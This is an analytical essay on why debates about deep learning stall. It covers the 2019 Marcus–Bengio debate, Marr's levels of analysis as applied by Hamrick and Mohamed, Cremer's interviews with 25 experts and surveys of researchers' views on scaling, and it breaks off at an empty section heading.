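# Why debates about deep learning stall, and whether shared conceptual frameworks help

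## The three disputes and what it means for them to stall

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training many-layered artificial neural networks. Training adjusts the connections inside a network so that it makes fewer errors. Deep learning became the dominant approach to AI after about 2012, and most well-known AI systems, including chatbots and image recognition, now use it. Researchers keep returning to three disputes about it: whether it is symbolic, whether it is enough to produce general intelligence, and whether people can trust it where mistakes could cause serious harm. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), two researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, complained that such debates "often seem to go around in circles" and partly blamed the lack of a common framework.

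### Networks, rules and language models

An artificial neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual layout, in which an input layer takes in data, one or more hidden layers transform it, and an output layer gives a response. During training, the network gives an answer for an example, and a program measures how far that answer is from the right one. An algorithm, usually backpropagation, then works back through the layers to find the small change in each weight that would reduce the error. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. "Deep" refers to the number of hidden layers, which lets later layers build complex features out of simpler ones from earlier layers.

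In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) gives the example of a network trained to receive a four-digit binary number and return the same number. Its training examples are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. After training, it correctly returns 1110 and 0110, which were not among the examples, but when given 1111 it typically returns 1110. All the training numbers were even, so the output unit for the last digit never had to produce anything but 0, and it still produces 0. Marcus reports that adding hidden layers does not help.

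A symbolic system works by applying explicit rules to discrete units combined in structures, as logic and computer programs do. Here the rule is f(x) = x. The program binds the variable x to a value, such as 1111, and returns that value. The same rule covers 10101, which is longer than any of the examples. Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* gives the everyday example of multiplying on paper, where the pupil works through the columns from the right and carries the extra digit, whatever the numbers are. The weakness is that somebody had to supply the rule. Marcus, who favours symbolic methods, grants that operations over variables by themselves explain nothing about learning. He also grants that engineers could patch his network to solve this one problem, and that success depends heavily on how they encode the numbers.

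A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it estimates which word or word fragment comes next, adds one to the text, and repeats. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could continue a story about two soldiers in a bar with a fluent line about spending all their money on drinks. But when the text described six frogs on a log, of which two leave while three join, GPT-2 put the total at seventeen. A symbolic program would compute 6 − 2 + 3 and get 7, but only after a person or another program had turned the sentence into a sum.

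Marcus took the frog question from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems) that he was developing. GPT-2 is long obsolete, and current models answer such questions easily. Benchmarks soon become too easy, as Millière notes, although the best models may still fail at other tasks in the area a benchmark covers.

### The three questions

*Is deep learning symbolic?* The dispute is over whether a trained network comes to use rules and variables or reaches similar answers some other way. This matters to engineers because a true rule holds for inputs that nobody has tested, whereas the copying network failed on the first odd number it was given. If training alone does not produce rule-like processing, designers may have to build it in.

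*Is deep learning enough for general intelligence?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad, roughly human-level ability, though there is no agreed definition. People's answers affect where they put money, computing power and their careers. Marcus argued in 2020 that time might be better spent on systems that build and update internal models of the world than on ever larger text predictors. Danny Lange, then head of AI at the software company Unity, took the other side in MIT Technology Review's *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020). He argued that researchers had hardly tried deep learning yet, because data, network designs and computing power had all been limited.

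*Can people trust deep learning in high-stakes use?* Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a clinical tool that uses electronic health records to predict which hospital patients will get worse. The hospital has to work out whether a warning comes early enough to act on, whether the records reflect unequal treatment of different groups, and what happens when staff tire of alerts. Making the network reliable would resolve only some of these questions. Marcus himself calls reliability one of many prerequisites for trust.

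The three questions are logically separate. A network could fall short of symbolic processing and still reach general intelligence, and a generally intelligent network could still be unfit for use in a hospital. In practice, people's answers to them tend to be linked. Marcus, for example, holds that robust intelligence requires symbolic machinery and that AI without robustness does not deserve trust, so his answer to the first question strongly affects his answers to the other two.

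### When a debate has stalled

Long disagreement is no proof of a stall. Two camps can disagree for decades while the evidence slowly narrows the gap. A stalled debate shows three signs that an outsider can check:

- Neither side says what would change its mind.
- Both sides absorb new results without moving.
- The participants use a key word in more than one sense.

A debate can show one of these signs and lack the others, so stalling comes in degrees.

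### The Montreal debate

On 23 December 2019 Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning. Vincent Boucher moderated the debate, titled "The Best Way Forward for AI", at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) quotes one sentence from each. Marcus said that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic". Bengio answered that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework".

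Bengio and Marcus disagreed less than those sentences suggest. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) found that they shared common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and differed over terminology and the history of the field. Marcus had already argued for hybrids in *Deep Learning* (2018), where he proposed joining networks, which are good at perception, to symbolic systems, which are good at inference. Bengio had written that year that machine learning seemed weak at generalising beyond its training data, which is the failure in Marcus's copying example. During the debate, Bengio discussed techniques for passing variables by name, which Marcus recognised as a standard symbolic device.

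The survey *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven Artificial Intelligence* (2022) likewise reports broad agreement in the wider discussion that new systems should handle abstract concepts and reason soundly, but disagreement over how to represent symbols in a network. But when asked three months later whether researchers should pursue hybrids, Lange told MIT Technology Review's audience that he did not think so. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had also called European investment in hybrids a "huge mistake".

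Marcus and Bengio still disagreed about two matters of substance. The first was what mechanism a robust system needs. In a written exchange after the event, which Marcus quotes, Bengio bet that variants of deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" on a very different substrate from classical AI, with human-like limits such as managing only a few levels of recursion. Marcus bet that any robust system would turn out to contain some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them. They also disagreed about how much knowledge designers should build in before training. Convolution, for example, is a built-in assumption that helps a network recognise a feature wherever it appears in an image. By Marcus's account, Bengio accepted it because it takes only "three lines of code", but was wary of adding much more. Marcus replied that the genome builds a good deal of structure into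 the brain, and that designers shouldn't be trying to minimise the number of bits they build in.

#### What they meant by "deep learning"

Much of the argument that followed was about how to define deep learning. Montreal.AI's event page, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five more pieces that Marcus and Bengio wrote between 26 December and 1 January. Marcus titled one of his "A research program is not a set of techniques", and Bengio's second reply consisted of his definition of deep learning.

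Bengio had already defined deep learning broadly. In a review for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described it as methods that learn several levels of representation by composing simple modules, each of which transforms the level below into something slightly more abstract. That definition doesn't exclude variables or reasoning, so a network with named variables still counts as deep learning. But the same review, as Marcus recalls in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, ended with a call for operations on large vectors to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. Marcus took that ambition to be part of what deep learning was, so he saw such a network as a change of course and subtitled his first response to the debate "The Deep Learning Pivot".

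The same shift affects the question of whether deep learning is sufficient. A year later, in Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus recalled that the topic was whether "big data and deep learning alone" were enough for AGI. Bengio was defending something broader, since he wanted networks that extract causes and modular structure. Marcus knew and liked that work but doubted that it would suffice.

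#### What they meant by "symbol"

People use the word "symbol" even less consistently. For Marcus, a symbol is a way of encoding something, such as the pattern of bits that stands for a letter or the output unit that stands for a word. In that sense, he says, all current systems use symbols. His claim is about symbol *manipulation*, which needs variables, values, bindings between the two, and operations that apply to every value. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing lecture by Bengio, Yann LeCun and Hinton, associates the logic-inspired tradition more narrowly with hand-designed rules of inference applied to hand-designed expressions. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) find that Hinton also tends to use "symbolic AI" narrowly, to mean expert systems that cannot learn, although researchers have long built symbolic systems that can.

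So "Is deep learning symbolic?" has at least three answers, depending on what "symbolic" means. If any encoding counts, the answer is trivially yes. If a person must have written the rules, the answer is no, almost by definition. The question needs research only if the test is whether a trained network has acquired variables and operations, and this is the version Marcus and Bengio took positions on.

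#### Whether results or arguments could move them

Two months before the debate, OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. Deep learning controlled the fingers, while a conventional procedure, Kociemba's algorithm, computed the moves. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, Marcus pointed out that deep learning had not computed the solution, and others asserted that the robot could have learned to do so with more training. Both remarks may be true, and neither side had to concede anything.

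People also classify the Go program AlphaGo differently. Millière lists victory over Go champions among the achievements of deep neural networks. Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid, because its networks evaluate positions within a symbolic search tree. In a forum review of his paper, *Gary Marcus four steps towards robust artificial*, the reviewer is puzzled by this kind of classification, since most people would call the hybrids Marcus cites deep learning. Without an agreed definition of deep learning, each success can be credited to either deep learning or hybrid systems.

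The remaining sign of a stalled debate is a refusal to say what would change one's mind, but Marcus does say what would change his. If somebody finds a network that works and its parts map perfectly onto symbol manipulation, he writes, that is a victory for both networks and symbols. If none of its parts do, symbols have lost. This is a real commitment, and he published it within two months of the debate. It is also hard to test, because someone must first work out what the network's components compute, and Marcus warns that the truth may be hard to discern. A partial match, surely the most likely finding, would fit neither of his two outcomes. In the passage Marcus quotes, Bengio makes a bet but doesn't say what result would show he had lost it.

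The Montreal debate was therefore only partly stalled. The participants were civil and agreed on a good deal, and one said what would show he was wrong. The clearest fault was loose vocabulary, which made it easier for both camps to accommodate each new result without changing their positions.

### Four explanations

Hamrick and Mohamed argue that debates like this one stall because the participants have no common framework, so one person talks about a system's goal while another talks about its machinery. They recommend the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed. A second explanation is that the science is unsettled and experts start from different beliefs. In 2019 nobody knew what larger networks would learn to do, so well-informed people could reasonably make opposite predictions. A third explanation is that words such as "symbolic" and "deep learning" are ambiguous.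 A fourth is that the tests are inconclusive, because a correct answer doesn't show how a system reached it, and a system can have an ability and still answer wrongly.

All four can be true together. Marcus and Bengio could have agreed on every definition and still made different predictions about variable binding, and no test in 2019 would have shown who was right.

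## The view that researchers lack a common framework, and the case for Marr's levels

Hamrick and Mohamed published their paper in April 2020, four months after the Montreal debate. They argued that people who debate machine learning have very different frames of reference, so they find it hard to compare evidence or see where they agree. Early researchers in computer science, engineering and cognitive science had the same trouble, they wrote, and responded by developing conceptual frameworks. A conceptual framework is a shared set of distinctions that people use to identify which question a claim answers and what evidence bears on it. Hamrick and Mohamed concluded that machine learning researchers should return to developing such frameworks, and that David Marr's levels of analysis are a good place to start.

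One precedent they cite is a speech by Allen Newell, the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) described a field in much the same state. Two researchers had sent a long questionnaire to people working on how programs should represent knowledge. They received about eighty replies, which Newell called "a veritable jungle of opinions", with no consensus on any question of substance. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from circuits up to programs, and Newell proposed adding a "knowledge level" for discussing what a system knows, apart from the data structures that hold the knowledge. He warned that any attempt to clarify the issues would at first be "one more entry into the cacophony".

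The appeal to history is therefore weaker than it looks. Newell proposed a framework in response to a confused debate, but that is not evidence that the framework ended the confusion. Marr had a different motive. He was dissatisfied with explanations of vision that stopped at neurons, or at programs that happened to work, and wanted an analysis of the task itself. He mentions help with arguments only as a further benefit.

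### Marr's three levels

Marr explained the levels in his book *Vision* (1982) with the example of a supermarket cash register.

The *computational level* is what problem the system solves and why. A cash register adds. To explain why it adds instead of, say, multiplying, Marr lists what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item.
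- The order in which goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

In mathematical terms, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and according to Marr they define addition. Multiplication breaks the rule for zero, because one free item would make the whole bill zero.

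The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations and procedures the system uses to solve the problem. Cash registers usually represent prices in Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first, and carry when a column comes to more than 9. They could use other representations and procedures and get the same total. Thirty-seven can also be written as 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice affects which operations are easy. Powers of 10 are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of 2 are easy to spot in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals.

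The *implementation level* is how those representations and procedures are physically realised or coded. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the cash register, which carries it out with transistors. Marr mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set for children, that was unbeatable at noughts and crosses.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a fact about one may be irrelevant to a claim about another. Marr used this to answer an objection common in his day, that the brain is quite unlike a computer because the brain works in parallel and the computer works serially. He replied that this is a difference in algorithm. A programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so the difference is no reason to think a computer couldn't perform the brain's tasks. Hamrick and Mohamed want machine learning researchers to treat objections in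 the same way, by identifying the level an objection belongs to and then asking whether it still supports the conclusion.

Their opening example is human language. At the computational level, the linguist Noam Chomsky held that language exists to organise thinking, because it lets people build complex ideas out of simpler ones and nest one idea inside another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello held that it exists for communication. At the algorithmic level, a follower of Chomsky might propose that people turn sentences into syntax trees, which are diagrams of how words group into phrases, and an opponent might object that trees leave out context. At the implementation level, one can ask how groups of neurons could encode a tree, or how far limited working memory restricts the algorithms a brain can run. Two people who argue about trees may disagree about what language is for, in which case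 evidence about trees alone won't resolve their disagreement.

### Whether a game-playing network knows what a paddle is

The paper's main case is DQN (deep Q-network), a 2015 DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from screen images. One of the games was Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. DQN learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward, in this case from points in the game.

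At the computational level, the goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. The Bellman equation expresses that goal mathematically:

Q(s, a) = the average of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. The immediate reward is r, and s′ is the next situation. The "max" selects the best next action, a′, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A player who knew the true Q for every situation would only need to take the action with the highest value.

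At the algorithmic level, DQN estimates those values by Q-learning. Suppose it values a move at 5. It makes the move, scores 1 point, and values the best action in the new situation at 6. Based on this result, with γ at 0.9, the move's value would be 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the program moves its estimate part of the way from 5 to 6.4. Other algorithms can be used for the same goal. SARSA, for example, uses the value of the action the player actually takes next, instead of the value of the best one available.

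At the implementation level, a neural network estimates the values from the pixels, because there are far too many possible screens to list a value for each. This level also includes the network's design and details such as the replay buffer, a store of past experience that the program samples during training.

Suppose a critic says that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle is. A defender answers that it plays as well as human experts, so it evidently knows enough. The critic says that a network which turns pixels into joystick movements has no proper way to handle objects. The defender answers that its task was to score points, not to find objects. All of these claims may be true, and the argument could continue indefinitely.

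Using Marr's levels, the defender can ask which level the critic's complaint concerns. If it is the computational level, the critic thinks points are the wrong goal for anyone who cares about understanding. The defender can accept this and discuss how to make discovering objects part of the system's goal. A system without a neural network could have the same narrow goal, so this complaint isn't about deep learning. If it is the implementation level, the complaint is that the network spreads information across many units, which may be a poor way to encode separate objects that combine in different ways. The defender can then propose a network with more structure, and both can compare it with the original on the same games.

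The example is persuasive, but it simplifies Marcus's complaint. In *Deep Learning*, he was objecting to the claim, in a widely circulated video, that the system had realised it should dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. He replied that "it doesn't really understand what a tunnel, or what a wall is". He cited experiments in which researchers at the company Vicarious tested a more efficient successor to DQN on slightly changed versions of Breakout, for example with the paddle at a different height or a wall in the middle of the screen, and the system failed. His complaint was mainly about what a trained network had learned, which these experiments tested, rather than the goal its designers had set or the type of network they had chosen.

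Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that Hamrick and Mohamed apply the levels to the training process rather than to the trained network. At the middle level, where Marr put both representations and algorithms, Hamrick and Mohamed discuss only algorithms. Their analysis therefore doesn't address whether the trained network represents a paddle, though that is the most natural reading of the complaint. Davies and Khakzar consider the omission understandable, since nobody can read a network's representations directly from its numbers, but they argue that newer methods of inspecting networks make the question answerable. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the middle level to trained models and try to infer their representations from evidence such as systematic errors and similarity judgements.

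In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later tested both Marcus's complaint and one of the remedies by making many Atari games easier and giving them to systems trained on the originals. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which exposed systems that had been inferring the ball's position from the opponent's paddle. People who had practised the original games improved on 13 of 15 altered ones. DQN and the other standard systems mostly got much worse, and even the most robust of them lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

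Blüml and colleagues also tested systems that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. These systems handled colour changes well and generally adapted better than a comparable pixel-based system, but they still did badly on most changes to the gameplay. This suggests that the problem isn't only in how the network encodes objects. The experiment didn't test the computational-level remedy, since these systems too were learning only to score points. It is a good example of how to make progress on the paddle question, but it shows no sign of drawing on Marr's levels. Blüml and colleagues don't cite Hamrick and Mohamed, and they start from the DQN team's own statement that such systems must generalise past experience to new situations.

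### Images, routes and hospital records

The other three case studies are shorter. The table sets them beside DQN, using Hamrick and Mohamed's classifications.

| Case | Computational level | Algorithmic level | Implementation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Choose actions that maximise reward | Q-learning, or another way to solve the Bellman equation | Network design, training settings, replay buffer |
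| Image network | Turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when objects move | A convolutional network, or another design | Running the network efficiently on processors |
| Travelling salesman problem | Find the shortest route that visits every city once | Search guided by rules of thumb | Rules of thumb that a programmer writes or a network learns |
| Hospital records | Improve patients' outcomes by predicting who will get worse | How to encode the records, and which predictive model to use | Security, links to other systems, effects on staff behaviour |

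The image network is the part of DQN that processes the screen. Hamrick and Mohamed include it to show that one can "zoom" in on a component and apply all three levels again. Doing so can reveal a mismatch between a component and its task. For example, convolution's insensitivity to position helps a network name an object but makes it harder to say where the object is.

For the travelling salesman problem, no known method finds the best route quickly in every case, so programs often search through possible routes and use rules of thumb to decide which to try first. The search is a symbolic procedure, but a trained network can supply the rules of thumb. Hamrick and Mohamed conclude that "symbolic reasoning" versus "deep learning" may be the wrong thing to argue about, since many systems already contain both. They would rather ask whether the search suits the goal and whether the network suits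 the search.

That is sensible advice for an engineer, but it doesn't address the harder part of the dispute. A person wrote the search procedure in this example, whereas Marcus and Bengio were arguing about what a network could learn to do. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the same levels to address that question but apply them differently, with symbols describing the problem at the computational level and neural networks describing the process at the algorithmic level.

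In the hospital case, designers might decide to group a patient's measurements into six-hour blocks. This choice affects what the model can predict and how well it will seem to perform in use, even though it looks like a technical detail at the algorithmic level. The levels also help people locate a problem before they try to fix it. Biased predictions may come from constraints on clinical care, which belong to the computational level, or from the way the designers encoded the data. If staff tire of constant alerts, the hospital might need a better filter, or it might need to reconsider how the system fits into patient care.

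### What the levels leave out

Hamrick and Mohamed admit that Marr's scheme has no explicit place for the social setting of a computer system. This is a serious omission for anyone using the levels to discuss trust. They discuss staff behaviour in the hospital case, but they have to group it with data encryption and software standards. No level obviously covers who is responsible for a missed warning, or whether patients agreed to the use of their records.

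Marr's scheme also lacks a level for learning, which is an awkward gap in a framework for machine learning. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Tomaso Poggio, who had developed the levels with Marr in the 1970s, proposed adding a level for learning above the computational one, and another for evolution above that. His reason was that an engineer who knows how a system can learn to recognise objects can build a machine that recognises them without understanding which algorithm the machine ends up using. Some researchers would therefore accept an account of the learning as a sufficient explanation, although Poggio thought that full understanding required all the levels.

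Poggio printed two colleagues' objections at the end of his paper. Joel Leibo couldn't see how to describe a complex system completely at a "learning" level, as one can at Marr's levels, and suspected that evolution was just another learning algorithm. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so there should be two sets of three levels, one for learning and one for the finished ability.

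Nishihara's suggestion seems better, and it would also resolve the problem in the DQN case. In the analysis of learning, the goal is to maximise reward, the algorithm is Q-learning, and the network is part of the implementation. In the analysis of the trained player, the goal is to pick a good move for each screen, and the algorithmic level covers whatever representations and procedures the network has acquired, which is where the question about the paddle belongs. Poggio wrote that any complete list of levels is arbitrary and that his colleagues' versions might be logically better than his own.

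### Whether exposing assumptions leads to progress

Hamrick and Mohamed expect some readers to reject their classifications, and they call such disagreement "a desired outcome" because it brings differing assumptions into the open. The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow draws the opposite lesson from his own field in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024). He gives the example of recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. One could plausibly place them at any of the three levels, and in his experience debates about where they belong "do not produce meaningful answers".

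Both can be right, depending on the source of the disagreement. In the table above, a convolutional network is implementation in one row and algorithm in the next, but only because one row describes the whole game player and the other its visual system, so there is nothing to argue about. The contrast with Griffiths and colleagues matters more, because it gives researchers something to investigate. Someone who puts symbols at the algorithmic level is claiming that the system actually works by manipulating them, while someone who puts them at the computational level is claiming only that symbols describe the task well, and the underlying process might look quite different.

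The modest version of the claim, that the levels can expose hidden assumptions, holds up fairly well. The paddle example supports it, and so does the Montreal debate. Bengio expects a very different substrate, which is partly a claim about implementation, and Marcus expects variable binding, which is a claim about the algorithm. Both could be right, because a network might bind variables in a medium that looks nothing like a conventional program. The levels help less with their disagreement over how much knowledge to build in before training, which is about learning.

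Hamrick and Mohamed also make a stronger claim, that researchers who use the levels will be better equipped for the debates that "drive forward progress". They offer little evidence for it. They present four cases that they chose and analysed themselves, and report that the exercise helped them understand their own papers. They don't describe a real dispute that the levels changed, and they didn't measure whether people who use the levels misunderstand each other less or change their minds more. They could have run a simple trial, giving some opponents the levels and others no framework, then asking each person to restate the other side's claim. A later section covers how the levels have fared in actual disputes since 1982.

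Two examples suggest that the stronger claim needs more support than it has. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics who had used Marr's levels against them in a current dispute over what language models can teach linguists. They agree that researchers must be explicit about the level they mean, but the two sides still disagree, partly because they read the last few years of research differently. Similarly, Poggio knew the levels as well as anyone, yet in the same 2012 paper he judged that deep learning networks were "likely to be just a distraction".

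He wrongly predicted what a method would achieve, and sorting claims by level doesn't guard against that. Newell suggested in 1980 that trying to clarify such a field might be premature, and that researchers might only be able to muddle along until more evidence accumulates.

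## The view that the science is unsettled and experts start from different beliefs

Newell's suggestion fits the second explanation for why these debates stall, which is that researchers understand one another well enough but nobody yet has the evidence to settle them. Researchers are arguing about future systems, and the papers they read describe existing ones.

Such a disagreement can last even when both sides are reasonable. Suppose an optimist puts the chance that deep learning will lead to general intelligence at 80%, and a pessimist puts it at 20%. They agree that a new result is twice as likely if deep learning will lead to general intelligence as if it won't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each should double their odds. The optimist moves from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or about 89%, and the pessimist from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Both now think general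 intelligence is more likely to come from deep learning, but they still disagree. After four more independent results of the same strength, the pessimist would reach 89% and the optimist 99%.

The calculation assumes that both sides agree on what a result means. If the pessimist thinks the result was equally likely whichever side is right, they have no reason to change their mind. So background assumptions affect both what people believe at the start and how much they learn from each new finding.

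### What 25 experts disagreed about

Forecasting surveys show that experts disagree widely. In one, Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years of 2016. Some were highly confident that it would happen within a decade, while others saw only a 10% chance by the end of the century. But Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) point out in *Artificial Canaries* that such surveys "cannot tell us why experts disagree or what would change their minds".

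Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning in 2019 and early 2020, and published the results in 2021. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes each and were semi-structured, meaning that she asked core questions but let people explain their positions freely. She asked, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and whether image recognition shows that networks understand concepts. To keep the answers comparable, she defined high-level machine intelligence for everyone as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work, although no such tests existed.

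Cremer chose people for their relevant expertise and for variety, so her sample can't show how common each view is. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The others were philosophers, cognitive psychologists, mathematicians, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. She preferred people who were nearby or already familiar with the idea of high-level machine intelligence, and most of the sample worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley.

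Everyone Cremer interviewed thought deep learning was useful, but together they named 40 limitations. These ranged from the lack of conscious perception to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes small changes to an input to fool a network. Variable binding, on which Marcus had made his bet, was also on the list. Cremer warned that some of the 40 might be the same problem under different names.

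She then sorted the arguments into optimistic and pessimistic ones and looked for issues that people on both sides used to support opposite conclusions. She found five of these "origins" of disagreement, each with an open scientific question behind it:

- *Abstraction:* Do current neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- *Generalisation:* Is the way networks handle new data a reason for optimism?
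- *Explanatory, causal models:* Does intelligence require compact models of what causes what, and can deep learning build them?
- *Emergence of planning:* Will networks learn long-term planning if their training environment is complex enough?
- *Intervention:* Does deep learning need to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and can it?

#### The same facts, read two ways

On generalisation, optimists were impressed by how well trained networks handle test data, meaning examples that researchers hold back during training. Pessimists accepted that networks do well when there is plenty of labelled data and a well-defined task, but one of them said this "doesn't describe many tasks we care about". Pessimists also complained that each new feature requires a disproportionate amount of extra data. The two sides can therefore agree on a network's test score but disagree about how well the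 network will handle less familiar problems.

Optimists and pessimists can also interpret the same outputs from Marcus's copying network differently. The network copied new even numbers correctly but failed on an odd one. An optimist can point to the successes and expect more varied examples to fix the failure. A pessimist can reply that the network learned only what its examples covered, and that nobody can supply examples of everything.

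The disagreement over whether planning will emerge is similar. Both sides knew that networks had improved greatly with more data and computing power. Optimists thought further scaling might produce new skills such as reasoning and planning, and warned against underestimating it. Pessimists rarely believed that scaling alone would produce them. They regarded past success as a weak guide because researchers might already have picked the easiest applications.

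The tunnel that DQN dug through the wall in Breakout could be either an early sign of planning or a habit that happened to earn points. To find out which, Cremer proposed testing whether such systems plan or follow rules of thumb, and searching for games that nobody can win without planning.

#### Trust in scale and the search for missing insights

Cremer found two broader outlooks behind the five questions. Optimists thought it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries, and that trial and error with more computing power could do the rest, even without much better theory. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". Pessimists expected that essential insights were still missing. They often drew on what they knew of animal intelligence, and doubted that trial and error could reach a poorly defined goal.

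Most of the experts were careful about uncertainty and rarely took a definite stance. But people on both sides thought their own view reflected the uncertainty better. One optimist argued that anyone who gave a 0.1% chance of success within ten years must be more than 99% sure that many plausible accounts of AI progress were wrong. This is a fair point about overconfidence, but it doesn't show what the right probability is.

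Cremer concluded that scientific uncertainty causes experts to disagree, because they have too little data and interpret it in reasonable but opposing ways. Her interviews support this as a partial explanation, but they can't show that it is the main one because of how she identified the origins of disagreements. One cue she used when coding the interviews was whether a person said a particular word, such as "abstraction". If an optimist and a pessimist used that word for different things, she could have recorded a shared scientific question where there was only a misunderstanding. Cremer warned that the experts might have different notions of abstraction, generalisation and priors (what a system assumes before it sees data), and reported that they disagreed significantly about how to define deep learning.

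Cremer also did all the interviewing, note-taking and coding alone, so no one checked whether a second reader of the transcripts would find the same five origins. Several women declined to take part, and she reports a bias towards white men, who made up 23 of the 25 interviewees. The interviews took place before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. A later section covers how the predicted limitations turned out.

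Cremer and Whittlestone used the interviews to illustrate how researchers might find the most important questions. They drew a map of which abilities might depend on which others, and suggested that variable binding underlies grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation. If they are right, both sides should learn more from progress on variable binding than from progress on an isolated skill. But they drew the map themselves and called it far from definitive.

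### How views are distributed

Two larger surveys show how many researchers hold some of these views. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The paper reports answers from 327 people who had recently published at least twice at the field's main venues.

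One statement was that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the respondents, 51% agreed, and on average they guessed that 49% would. When the model could also learn from images or other data, 67% agreed. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the definition they thought the field should adopt. The even split could therefore come from different expectations about models, different meanings of "understand", or both.

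Respondents' guesses about scaling were much less accurate. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the data and computing power that could exist this century. Only 17% agreed. Respondents also underestimated support for two views about built-in knowledge, each by at least 12 percentage points. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems.

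These errors count against the idea that experts understand each other and lack only evidence. A sceptic about scaling could have spent a whole paper attacking what looked like the majority view, when most readers already agreed with the sceptic. Michael and colleagues warn that such mistakes lead to wasted effort and "needless fights". Still, people can misjudge how many others hold a view without misunderstanding the view itself. An average guess near 50% can also come from a wide spread of guesses, and the guesses about scaling did vary a lot.

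The sample has biases. It covers about 5% of eligible researchers, and 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, where strong opinions about scaling are common.

AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. About two-thirds worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to a forum summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about large language models. That is a narrower question, because a person could doubt language models and still expect a lot from scaling up other kinds of system.

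The 24 researchers who prepared the AAAI report also thought current systems lacked, among other things, long-term planning, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. These weaknesses closely match three of Cremer's five origins, so the same questions still divided the field five years later, in early 2025.

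The two surveys don't establish a trend, because their questions and respondents differed. But in both, most respondents doubted that scaling would be enough, at a time when companies were spending heavily on it. In the 2022 survey, more than 72% thought the field focused too much on scaling. A field's work can evidently differ from what most of its members believe, which makes a social explanation attractive.

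### Careers, funding and loyalty

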